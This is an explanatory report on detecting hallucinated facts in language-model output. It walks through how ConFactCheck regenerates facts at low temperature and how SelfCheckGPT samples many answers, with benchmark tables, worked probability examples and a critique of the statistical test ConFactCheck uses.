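# Detecting hallucinated facts by regenerating them and comparing the versions with an LLM judge

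## Hallucinated facts and the idea of asking again

A large language model writes by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another, and it sometimes produces hallucinations, which are statements that sound plausible but are false or unsupported. Hallucination detection means trying to find these statements after the model has written them. Many methods compare the text with an outside source such as an encyclopedia. Others use only the model, asking it again about what it stated and checking whether the answers agree.

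Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, give an example in which a model writes that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. The last date is wrong, since Italy won in 2006 and Argentina's third title came in 2022, but nothing in the wording sets it apart from the other two. A program that checks thousands of answers may have no reference text to consult, but it can still ask the model which years Argentina won. This time the model answers 1978, 1986 and 2022. The two versions disagree about the last date, so at least one of them is wrong, and the checker marks the original as suspect.

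### Which errors count

Definitions of hallucination are broad. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) includes content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis. This covers at least two problems that need different checks. If a user supplies a quarterly report showing 5% growth and the model's summary gives 15%, the summary is unfaithful to the document, and comparing the two texts is enough to show it. If the user asks who won the 2006 World Cup without supplying a document, a wrong answer is an error about the world, and there is no supplied text to compare it with.

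Gupta and colleagues use the older terms "intrinsic" for an output that contradicts its input and "extrinsic" for a factual error with no grounding in the training data. They consider extrinsic errors the harder problem because the training data is enormous and users usually cannot inspect it. Asking again is a technique for detecting extrinsic errors.

A simpler method is to give the finished answer to a model and ask what is wrong with it. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested current models on roughly this task, using factual errors in text and faithfulness errors in records of AI agents at work. The models had some ability to detect hallucinations but were much less reliable at locating the wrong words and correcting them. This is a reason to look for a more structured procedure.

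### Errors that change and errors that stay

Some false answers are arbitrary and change when the model is asked the same question again. Researchers often call these confabulations. Other false answers stay the same each time, perhaps because the model's training data contained a myth or an outdated figure.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, illustrate the difference with a question from Med-HALT, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. It describes a 24-year-old woman who is 28 weeks pregnant, has a fever and joint pain, and is being tested for Lyme disease. Two small models from Meta's Llama 3 family get the question wrong, and an ordinary accuracy score does not distinguish between them. When Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the answer options, Llama3-8B chose different answers depending on the order, while Llama3-8B-Instruct, the version trained to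 follow instructions, kept choosing tetracycline. Unlike amoxicillin, tetracycline has known risks for pregnant women.

They link each behaviour to a different harm. Shifting answers confuse users, even experts, erode trust in the model, and let a user with an agenda pick whichever answer suits them. Persistent errors spread misinformation, because everyone who asks gets the same false answer and a user who asks twice gets what looks like confirmation.

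Accuracy scores don't show how a model's errors divide between the two kinds. Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both score about 35% on Med-HALT, yet shuffling the options changed Llama2's answer on about 60% of questions and Llama3's on 31%. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, most of the errors that Ganesh and colleagues found were persistent. These models are old and small, and shuffling options differs from asking the same question twice, so the percentages probably don't apply to current chatbots.

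The distinction does seem to carry over. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and annotated the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. It found a handful of clear inconsistencies, but it also found chatbots presenting outdated information as current, an error that can recur unchanged every day. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test that repeats easy questions and gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly every time. The best model scored 92.4%. The remaining 7.6% does not separate the two kinds of error, because a question the model always misses counts the same as one it misses once.

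### How often models state false facts

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on the benchmark, gets 68% right and has a net score of 46. It therefore gets about 22% wrong, and declines or partially answers the other 10% or so. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the error rate should be lower in everyday use.

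Artificial Analysis defines "hallucination rate" differently, as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct. For Fable 5.1, that is roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11% and the highest net score, 54, which together imply that it answers about 59% of questions correctly and only 5% incorrectly. Carbon gives fewer correct answers than Fable but declines far more often when it would otherwise be wrong. Because hallucination rates can have different denominators, a quoted rate is unclear unless its denominator is given.

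Developers' own figures are harder to interpret. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI first published a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered them to 2% and 9.4% on launch day, and later restored the original values. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the accompanying technical document barely describes the test and omits even the number of items. That document, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), does describe an evaluation on conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI warns that such conversations are especially prone to hallucination and that error rates on them should not be taken as rates in ordinary use.

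The harm is easiest to document in court filings, where a false citation leaves a record. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a sanctions order of more than $110,000 against attorneys who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. By June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations that AI had made up, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. (The 4.2% in Voss's title is close to Carbon's share of wrong answers among all questions; Artificial Analysis' own hallucination rate for the model is the 11% above.)

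### The parts of a check

A legal brief or a biography contains many claims, most of which may be true, so checking usually starts by splitting the text into atomic facts, the smallest pieces that can be true or false alone. "Argentina won the World Cup in 1978 and 2006" contains two, one true and one false. Methods differ in how small they make the pieces. Some use short sentences, while others, including Gupta and colleagues' ConFactCheck, pick out a single name, date or number and treat it as the expected answer to a question.

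The checker then needs access to the model, and often has very little. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) uses "black-box" for methods that do not need the model's internal parameters. A company that rents a model through a vendor's interface usually has only black-box access. It can send as many questions as it will pay for and read the answers, but it cannot examine the network's internals for signs of uncertainty.

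After regenerating a fact, a detection method has to compare the new version with the original. Exact string matching would fail because "World Cup" and "FIFA World Cup" are different strings that mean the same tournament. Many methods therefore use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to decide whether two versions mean the same thing. The judge should decide that those two names match and that "2006" and "2022" do not. It compares only meaning, so two identical false dates still count as a match.

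### Temperature

Whether the second version agrees with the first depends partly on a setting called temperature. At each step, the model assigns a probability *p* to every possible next token. The software in effect raises each *p* to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It then draws a token at random according to these adjusted probabilities.

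Suppose each year is one token, and a model completing a sentence about Argentina's third World Cup title gives 2022 a probability of 0.50, 2006 a probability of 0.30 and 2014 a probability of 0.20. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the probabilities are squared to give 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each square by their sum, 0.38, gives the middle column below. At a temperature of 0.2, the exponent is 5, and the probability of 2022 rises to about 0.92.

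| Candidate year | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 2006 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 2014 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

At a temperature near zero, the software almost always picks the top candidate. Lowering the temperature doesn't add knowledge or change the order of the candidates.

This example shows why asking again can work. At temperature 1, the model writes 2006 in three answers out of ten. If the checter then asks for the year at temperature 0.2, and the new question leaves the underlying probabilities unchanged, the model answers 2022 with probability 0.92, and the mismatch exposes the error. If the first two probabilities were swapped, making 2006 the most likely answer, the same low-temperature question would return 2006 with probability 0.92, and the error would pass as a match. A checker could instead ask ten times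 at temperature 1 and get roughly five answers of one year, three of another and two of the third. This spread reveals the model's uncertainty whichever year is most likely, but it takes ten calls instead of one.

### How researchers score a detector

Most detectors give each fact a suspicion score and flag any fact that scores above a threshold the user chooses. The scores in this example are invented.

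| Fact in the answer | True or false | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina won the World Cup in 2006 | False | 0.9 |
| Argentina won in 1978 | True | 0.6 |
| Argentina won in 1986 | True | 0.5 |
| Argentina hosted the 1986 tournament | False | 0.3 |
| The team plays in sky blue and white | True | 0.1 |

Precision is the share of flagged facts that are false. With a threshold of 0.4, the detector flags three facts, one of which is false, so precision is 1/3. Recall is the share of false facts that the detector flags, here one of two, or 1/2. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 flags both false facts and raises recall to 1, but the detector still flags the two true dates.

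Because the threshold has to be chosen, researchers prefer measures that cover all thresholds, such as AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false fact has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The table has two false facts and three true ones, which make six pairs. The false fact at 0.9 scores higher than all three true ones and the false fact at 0.3 scores higher than only one, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

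AUC-PR summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each false fact in the ranking. Here the false facts are in first and fourth place, where precision is 1/1 and 2/4, so the average is 0.75. Guessing scores the share of items that are false, not a fixed 0.5. That share is 0.4 here, but it would be 0.8 in a collection where four facts in five were hallucinated, so an AUC-PR of 0.75 can be good or poor depending on the data.

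### Three positions

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) separated methods that retrieve outside evidence from methods that draw on the model's own knowledge or estimate its uncertainty. The current disagreement is similar and has three main positions. The first is to regenerate each fact once at low temperature, on the grounds that a model that has learned a fact will produce it again and that one targeted question takes little compute. The second is to draw many varied samples, because a single repeat cannot show how widely the model's answers vary. The third is to check each fact against a source outside the model, because a model can repeat a false answer as consistently as a true one.

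## The case for regenerating each fact once at low temperature

ConFactCheck, which Gupta and colleagues presented at a conference in Mumbai in December 2025, regenerates each fact in an answer once, at low temperature.

### The procedure step by step

The program first resolves references in a finished answer, so that a sentence beginning "He won" names the person who won, and then splits the answer into sentences. It finds the key facts in each sentence with named-entity recognition, a standard technique for marking names, dates and numbers. Gupta and colleagues also tried picking words by part of speech and at random, and the detection scores hardly changed in either case.

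For each key fact, a small language model built on Google's T5 writes a question, given the sentence containing the fact as context and the fact itself as the intended answer. A larger model, either the one that wrote the original answer or a different one, then answers the question at low temperature without seeing the sentence. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini judges each pair of original and regenerated facts, marking it 0 if they match and 1 if they don't.

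Facts marked 0 go through one more test. While answering a question, the model assigns a probability to every candidate token, and the program looks at the top five. If those five probabilities are close to equal, the program treats the model as unsure and changes the 0 to a 1. The score of a sentence with *n* key facts is the average of their marks:

score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

For a longer passage, the program averages the sentence scores. In pseudocode:

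```
for each sentence S in the answer, with references resolved:
    for each key fact a in S:
        q = write_question(a, S)               # T5 model
        f, probs = answer_question(q)          # low temperature
        s[a] = 0 if judge_match(a, f) else 1   # GPT-4.1 mini
        if s[a] == 0 and near_uniform(probs):  # top five tokens
            s[a] = 1
    score[S] = average of s[a] over all key facts in S
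```

The Argentina sentence from the start of this report has three key facts, because the tagger keeps the list of years together.

| Key fact | Regenerated fact | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Argentina | 0 |
| World Cup | FIFA World Cup | 0 |
| 1978, 1986 and 2006 | 1978, 1986 and 2022 | 1 |

If the two matching facts also pass the probability test, the sentence scores 1/3. The mark covers the whole list of years, so a user can't tell from the mark alone which year is wrong, but comparing the two lists makes it obvious.

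Gupta and colleagues work through a second, hypothetical example, in which the method does worse. The sentence correctly states that Argentina won the FIFA World Cup in 2022. For the key fact "2022", the question is when Argentina won the FIFA World Cup. The model lists all three winning years, and the pair gets a 1 because a list of three years is not the same as 2022. The probability test then changes the mark for "Argentina" from 0 to 1. The true sentence therefore scores 2/3, twice the score of the earlier false sentence. The example illustrates the steps and is not a measured result, but a real run could go wrong in both of these ways.

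### Why ask only once

Gupta and colleagues object to the number of calls that sampling methods such as SelfCheckGPT need. ConFactCheck needs one call per key fact and one for the judge, so checking a short answer takes only a few. It doesn't require an encyclopedia, a search engine, training on labelled examples, or access to the model's weights.

The ConFactCheck paper also argues that its scores are more stable. A method that draws random samples can give the same answer a different score on each run unless the user fixes the random seed. ConFactCheck asks its questions at temperature 0, so in principle the same answer always gets the same score. A company that uses a score threshold to decide which answers go to a human reviewer would want that consistency.

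The last advantage is that the method marks the specific phrase that may be wrong, such as a date, whereas an editor given a single score for a paragraph knows only that something in it may be wrong. In one case from the ConFactCheck paper, a model correctly identified a White House office building as the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it was constructed in 1952. ConFactCheck correctly flagged the year, since construction ran from 1871 to 1888. The paper lists this case as a limitation because the benchmark counted the answer as correct, so the flag lowered ConFactCheck's score, but it is a success for someone who wants to find every false statement.

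### Detection scores

Gupta and colleagues tested ConFactCheck with two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, on four datasets. NQ-Open, HotpotQA and WebQA contain factual questions, and the HotpotQA questions require more than one step of reasoning. WikiBio contains 238 biographies that GPT-3 wrote, with a label for each sentence.

They compared it with five other detectors. Two are versions of SelfCheckGPT. SelfCheck-MQAG uses questions to compare samples, and SelfCheck-Prompt prompts a model to compare them. SAC³ uses reworded versions of the user's question. INSIDE draws several answers and measures their spread in the model's internal representations. HaDes is a classifier that uses word-level features such as average probability. The figures are AUC-PR scores.

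| Dataset and model | ConFactCheck | SelfCheck-Prompt | SelfCheck-MQAG | SAC³ | INSIDE | HaDes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, Llama 3.1 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| NQ-Open, Qwen2.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| WebQA, Llama 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
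| WebQA, Qwen2.5 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| WikiBio, Llama 3.1 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.83 | – | – | – |
| WikiBio, Qwen2.5 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.83 | – | – | – |

ConFactCheck beats HaDes, SAC³, SelfCheck-MQAG and INSIDE in every comparison. Against SelfCheck-Prompt it wins three of the eight comparisons, ties one and loses four, including both on WikiBio, the only dataset of long texts. Both methods average 0.785 across the eight. According to the abstract, ConFactCheck is more accurate than existing baselines, but according to the paper's conclusion it performs "on par", and the table supports the conclusion. Several gaps are only 0.02 or 0.03, and the table has no error bars, so some individual wins and losses could be noise.

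Model size made little difference within the range tested. AUC-PR on NQ-Open was 0.69, 0.73 and 0.71 for Microsoft's Phi-3 models with about 4, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and it varied similarly little on the other two question sets. These models are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, which make fewer errors and probably different ones.

### Calls and seconds

The timings come from NQ-Open, with the open models running on the researchers' own graphics cards.

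| Method | Seconds with Llama 3.1 | Seconds with Qwen2.5 | Calls or samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSIDE | 4.89 | 5.68 | 10 |
| ConFactCheck | 9.51 | 9.03 | 3.8 |
| SelfCheck-Prompt | 13.35 | 12.16 | 20 |
| SAC³ | 15.46 | 29.37 | 5 |
| SelfCheck-MQAG | 58.9 | 47.94 | 20 |

With Llama, ConFactCheck makes about a fifth as many calls as SelfCheck-Prompt but is only 1.4 times as fast. That works out at 2.5 seconds per call for ConFactCheck and 0.67 seconds per sample for SelfCheck-Prompt. Gupta and colleagues don't break the time down, but ConFactCheck also has to run a tagger and a question writer and wait for the judge, while software can often generate many samples of the same answer in parallel. INSIDE is faster than both but needs access to the model's internals.

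Most of ConFactCheck's speed advantage also depends on giving SelfCheck-Prompt 20 samples. In a separate comparison on WebQA with Llama, SelfCheck-Prompt with five samples took 8.4 seconds against ConFactCheck's 8.77, and its AUC-PR stayed at 0.54. ConFactCheck still detected errors better, at 0.66, but WebQA with Llama is SelfCheck-Prompt's worst result in the main table. If five samples are also enough on HotpotQA or WikiBio, where SelfCheck-Prompt scores higher with Llama, it would be both better and about as fast there, but this was not tested.

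ConFactCheck also needs more calls for longer texts. The 3.8 calls are for short answers with about 2.8 key facts each. A biography with 40 key facts would take 41 calls, while a sampling method can still draw 20 samples, though each sample is longer and needs more comparing. For long documents, sampling could therefore take less compute.

### What a match compares

On the three question sets, Gupta and colleagues generated the original answers at temperature 1 and regenerated the facts at low temperature. The original is therefore a random draw from the model's distribution over answers, and the regenerated fact is nearly always the most probable answer. A match means that the original was also the most probable answer.

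In the earlier example, the model gives three candidate years probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The table shows what happens to 100 original answers, depending on which candidate is true. It assumes that the new question leaves these probabilities unchanged, that the judge makes no mistakes, and that there is no probability test.

| Which answer is true | True, passes | True, flagged | False, passes | False, flagged |
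|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one at 0.50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| The one at 0.30 | 0 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| The one at 0.20 | 0 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| None of them | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

When the top answer is true, the check flags every wrong answer and no true ones. When the true answer is the one at 0.30, the check flags all 30 true answers but only 20 of the 70 false ones, and passes the other 50. It flags half of the answers in every row, so the user can't tell from the number of flags which row applies.

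The check therefore works well only to the extent that the model's top answers are true. It is often reasonable to assume they are, but when they are, asking the original question at temperature 0 is a simpler remedy. In the first row, that would return the true answer all 100 times and leave no errors to detect. Some of ConFactCheck's measured success must come from catching errors that sampling at temperature 1 introduced. It is hard to know how much, because the published experiments on the question sets include no run with original answers generated at low temperature.

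If the original answer was also greedy, meaning that the model took the top token at every step, repeating the same question would return the same answer and reveal nothing. The check then relies on the change of wording, which can expose an error because the token probabilities depend on the preceding text. A model that has just written "1978, 1986 and" may continue with one year but give another when asked directly when Argentina last won. This mismatch is useful because it shows that the model's answer depends on the context, but it is a different signal from the one in the table above.

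On WikiBio, GPT-3 wrote the biographies and Llama or Qwen answered the questions about them, so the scores of 0.86 and 0.85 measure how well one model's top answers expose another model's errors. Gupta and colleagues also tested one model's answers against another's on two of the question sets. When Qwen checked Llama's answers, AUC-PR was 0.71 on NQ-Open and 0.63 on WebQA, slightly below the 0.73 and 0.66 that Llama got when checking itself. When Llama checked Qwen's answers, the scores were 0.81 and 0.70, compared with 0.80 and 0.71 when Qwen checked itself. Two models of similar size seem to be about equally good at checking the same answers.

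### Greedy and beam decoding

Finding the model's most probable answer is harder when the answer is several tokens long. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and can miss the answer that is most probable overall. Suppose one first token has a probability of 0.5 and its best continuation 0.4, while another first token has a probability of 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses the 0.5 token and produces an answer with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The alternative has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Beam decoding would find this alternative because it keeps several partial answers at each step (ConFactCheck keeps five) and picks the best complete one.

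| Dataset | Llama 3.1, greedy | Llama 3.1, beam | Qwen2.5, greedy | Qwen2.5, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| HotpotQA | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| WebQA | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| WikiBio | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Beam decoding raises AUC-PR by 0.01 to 0.05 on the question sets but does not improve it on WikiBio. Gupta and colleagues suggest that exploring several paths makes the regenerated fact more likely to be correct but requires more computation. This fits the analysis above, since a better search for the top answer helps whenever that answer is true.

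The headline results all use beam decoding. With greedy decoding, which is the relevant case for users who can only get greedy answers, ConFactCheck no longer leads SelfCheck-Prompt on HotpotQA with Qwen (both score 0.82), and it falls slightly behind on NQ-Open (0.79 against 0.80), where the two had tied.

### The probability test

A match does not show how probable the second-best answer was. If the model wrote 2006 and generates 2006 again, the judge reports a match whether the model gave that year a probability of 0.99 or 0.50. The probability test should separate these cases. In the second row of the table of 100 answers, it could flag the 50 false answers that passed. It would also flag the 50 true answers in the first row, where the probability is just as low, so it would find more errors but with lower precision.

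Gupta and colleagues report AUC-PR on the question sets with and without the test.

| Model | Version | NQ-Open | HotpotQA | WebQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Matching only | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 | With probability test | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 | Matching only | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 | With probability test | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The relative gains range from 1% to 18% and are much larger for Llama. Without the test, ConFactCheck beats SelfCheck-Prompt in only one of these six settings (WebQA with Llama, 0.56 to 0.54), ties it in two and scores lower in three. Its competitive scores therefore depend on how the test uses the probabilities.

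It is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two cumulative distributions, curves that give the share of values at or below each point. The statistic *D* is the largest vertical gap between the curves. The larger the gap, the smaller the p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least that large if the data really came from the distribution under test. ConFactCheck takes the model's raw scores *z* for the top five tokens and turns them into five probabilities that add up to 1:

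*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*₅))

If the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value below 0.05, the program treats the probabilities as non-uniform and the model as confident. Otherwise it marks the fact as hallucinated.

The intention makes sense, but a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is designed for a sample of observations, and five probabilities that must add up to 1 are not an ordinary sample. The description also doesn't specify what the program compares. It could run a one-sample test, which treats the five probabilities as points that should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, or a two-sample test, which compares them with five values of 0.2. The table shows the p-values for a confident model, the running example, and a model with no preference.

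| Top five probabilities | One-sample p | Two-sample p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.0008 | 0.079 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.0006 | 1 |

A working test would give a small p-value in the first row and large ones in the other two, but the one-sample version gives its smallest p-value for the model with no preference. That model's five values are all 0.2, so they sit at a single point instead of spreading evenly from 0 to 1, and the gap at that point is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. For the sharp peak, four of the five values are near zero and the gap is almost the same, at 0.79. This version would therefore classify both models as confident and flag only some of the cases in between.

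The two-sample version puts the three rows in the right order but can never reach significance. Because the probabilities add up to 1, they cannot all lie below 0.2 or all above it, so *D* is at most 0.8. Of the 252 ways to interleave two samples of five, 20 produce a gap of 0.8 or more, so the smallest possible p-value is 20/252, or about 0.079. That is above 0.05, so every matching fact would be labelled a hallucination and every sentence would score 1. The reported results probably did not come from this version, because they change with the tagger and the decoding method, and identical scores would not.

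The two-sample version would work for regenerated facts with several tokens, such as "FIFA World Cup", if the program pooled the tokens' probabilities. With the top five probabilities from two tokens in one test, it would compare ten values with ten. Two sharp peaks would then give a p-value of about 0.002, while two flat distributions would still give 1. One-token answers would still always fail. Alternatively, the program may have compared the running total of the five probabilities with 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which would also work roughly as intended.

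The paper doesn't mention pooling. Its pseudocode has no index for token position, and in one place it refers to the "top-5 generations", which could mean five beam search candidates instead of five tokens. The paper links to a code repository that should show which calculation produced the gains, but the link did not open in December 2026. Anyone reproducing the method will have to choose a calculation, and the obvious choices don't work.

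Rescaling the top five probabilities to sum to 1 can also make an uncertain model look fairly confident. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.10, the next four have 0.01 each, and the other 0.86 is spread over thousands of tokens. After rescaling, the top token has 0.71 and the next four have 0.07 each. The top five probabilities also don't distinguish uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording. Even when nearly all the probability is on answers naming the same tournament, the first token may be split between "FIFA" and "World".

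### Whether temperature zero gives the same answer twice

A model at temperature 0 often produces different text from the same prompt, although in theory its output should never vary. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, describes an experiment in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one request to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. It also quotes a warning from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that results at this setting "will not be fully deterministic".

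The cause is mostly that servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), explains that the load on a server varies unpredictably and the batch size varies with it. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and everything after it may then change too. The lab got 1,000 identical completions when it used low-level routines that give the same result for any batch size.

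How much this affects ConFactCheck depends on the length of the answers and how close the candidates are. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature 0 and got distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o mini and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models in ConFactCheck's main tests. Those figures count any difference in the text, and most differences were small. The average word overlap between Llama's outputs was 0.97, where 1 means identical. Slightly changing the prompt caused more variation than repeating it, and raised Llama's share of distinct outputs to 27%.

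Fu (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that token probabilities vary noticeably between runs unless they are close to 0 or 1. Short answers such as names and dates are probably less affected, because fewer tokens can flip, and a model that knows a name or date well should give it every time. Even if the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, rounding would almost never change which one ranks first. Results are unstable mainly when the top tokens are nearly tied, since the match itself can then flip, or when a fact is near the threshold of the probability test. Gupta and colleagues' claim of stable scores therefore holds up fairly well, especially for a user who runs the model on a private machine with a fixed batch size.

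But a stable score can still be wrong. *GYROval* cites the researcher Miller's warning against evaluating models at temperature 0, because lowering the temperature can introduce bias. In Miller's example of a true-or-false question answered with one token, going from temperature 1 to 0 raised the variance of the estimate from 1/12 to 1/4 and moved its expected value from 2/3 to 3/4. Similarly, in the running example, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the model at temperature 0 gives the most likely answer every time, even though that answer's probability is only 0.50.

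### Temperature and probabilities on current APIs

ConFactCheck needs a low temperature for regeneration and token probabilities for its second test. Vendors of the leading models have been withdrawing both. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) noted that GPT-5 did not let users set the temperature, so its researchers ran the same task three times instead. The overall success rate stayed near 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. A fact checker depends on individual results, which can vary like this even when the overall rate is stable.

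According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can use the settings for temperature and token probabilities only if they turn the model's reasoning off. They can do this on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so neither setting is available on those two.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and the related sampling settings, and warns that some values return an error. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page requires developers using that earlier model on AWS to set temperature to 1 or leave it out. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many vendors, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7. This is riskier than returning an error, because a checker written for temperature 0 would keep running with different sampling, and the change might go unnoticed.

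If the vendor fixes the temperature at 1, the regenerated fact is a random draw. The running example shows how this affects a single repeat. "Errors caught" is recall, and "correct flags" is precision.

| Which answer is true | Repeat at temperature 0 | Repeat at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The one at 0.50 | 100% of errors caught, 100% correct flags | 74% of errors caught, 60% correct flags |
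| The one at 0.30 | 29% of errors caught, 40% correct flags | 59% of errors caught, 66% correct flags |

At a fixed temperature of 1, the check gets much worse when the top answer is true, because half of the true originals are now compared with a different second answer. It improves when the top answer is false, because a false original is no longer compared with the same false answer every time. The method still has some use at this temperature, but regenerating only once is no longer justified, because a single random repeat is a very small sample. A user who can't lower the temperature has good reason to draw more.

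The cost argument is also weaker for models that always reason before answering. Anthropic states that reasoning is always on for Claude Fable 5.2 and that the model determines how much to do. ConFactCheck requires a short question for every key fact, and even a one-word answer may come with a lot of hidden reasoning text. Developers can lower the effort setting, which should reduce the cost.

Because many commercial models hide their probabilities, Gupta and colleagues suggest sending the text through an open model for both checks. This restores the full procedure, since a company can run an open model at temperature 0 with beam decoding and read every probability. It also changes the test, because a match now means that the open model's top answer agrees with the commercial model's claim. The results for Llama and Qwen checking each other are encouraging, but those two models are about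 the same size. If a small open model checks a commercial model that can recall far more facts, many mismatches will probably be correct claims about facts the small model never learned.

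## The case for drawing many varied samples

A single answer at a temperature near zero looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.96 or 0.50. In 20 answers at temperature 1, it would appear about 19 times in the first case and about 10 times in the second. Researchers who favour sampling therefore ask the same question many times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary, and treat disagreement as a sign that the model is guessing.

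### SelfCheckGPT

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) applied this idea to long answers from models that return only text. They reasoned that a model that has learned about a person should give the same facts each time it describes that person, while invented details should change.

SelfCheckGPT generates the answer under test at temperature 0, then sends the same prompt another 20 times at temperature 1. The original is therefore close to the model's top answer, and the samples show how much probability the model gives to other answers. ConFactCheck's experiments on question sets did the reverse, comparing a randomly sampled original with a nearly fixed repeat.

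The most accurate of the five versions, SelfCheck-Prompt, uses an LLM judge. The judge receives one sample as context and one sentence from the original answer, and answers yes or no to whether the context supports the sentence. The program records 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for anything else. A sentence's score is the average over all *n* samples:

score = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*

If six of 20 samples support a sentence and 14 don't, the sentence scores 0.7. But a sample can fail to support a sentence without contradicting it. If a biography correctly states where someone went to school and half the samples leave out schooling, the judge should answer no for that half, so the true sentence scores at least 0.5. The score depends on how often the model mentions a fact as well as how consistently it states it.

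To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages about 238 subjects, mostly people. They chose the subjects at random from the longest fifth of the articles in a biography dataset, to avoid very obscure ones. Annotators labelled 40% of the 1,908 sentences as entirely made up, 33% as partly wrong and 27% as accurate. Gupta and colleagues later tested ConFactCheck on this collection, which they call WikiBio.

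The table gives AUC-PR for finding every sentence with an error and for finding only the entirely made-up sentences. The second task excludes 32 passages that GPT-3 had invented from start to finish.

| Method | Any error | Entirely made up |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.730 | 0.297 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, averaged | 0.832 | 0.389 |
| SelfCheckGPT with word counts | 0.856 | 0.410 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment classifier | 0.925 | 0.452 |
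| SelfCheck-Prompt | 0.934 | 0.532 |
| Judge with the real Wikipedia paragraph | 0.936 | 0.653 |

The word-count version works without a judge by counting how often each word of a sentence appears in the samples and scoring the sentence by its rarest word. The entailment classifier is a small model trained to decide whether one text implies or contradicts another. It performs almost as well as the judge on the first task with much less compute.

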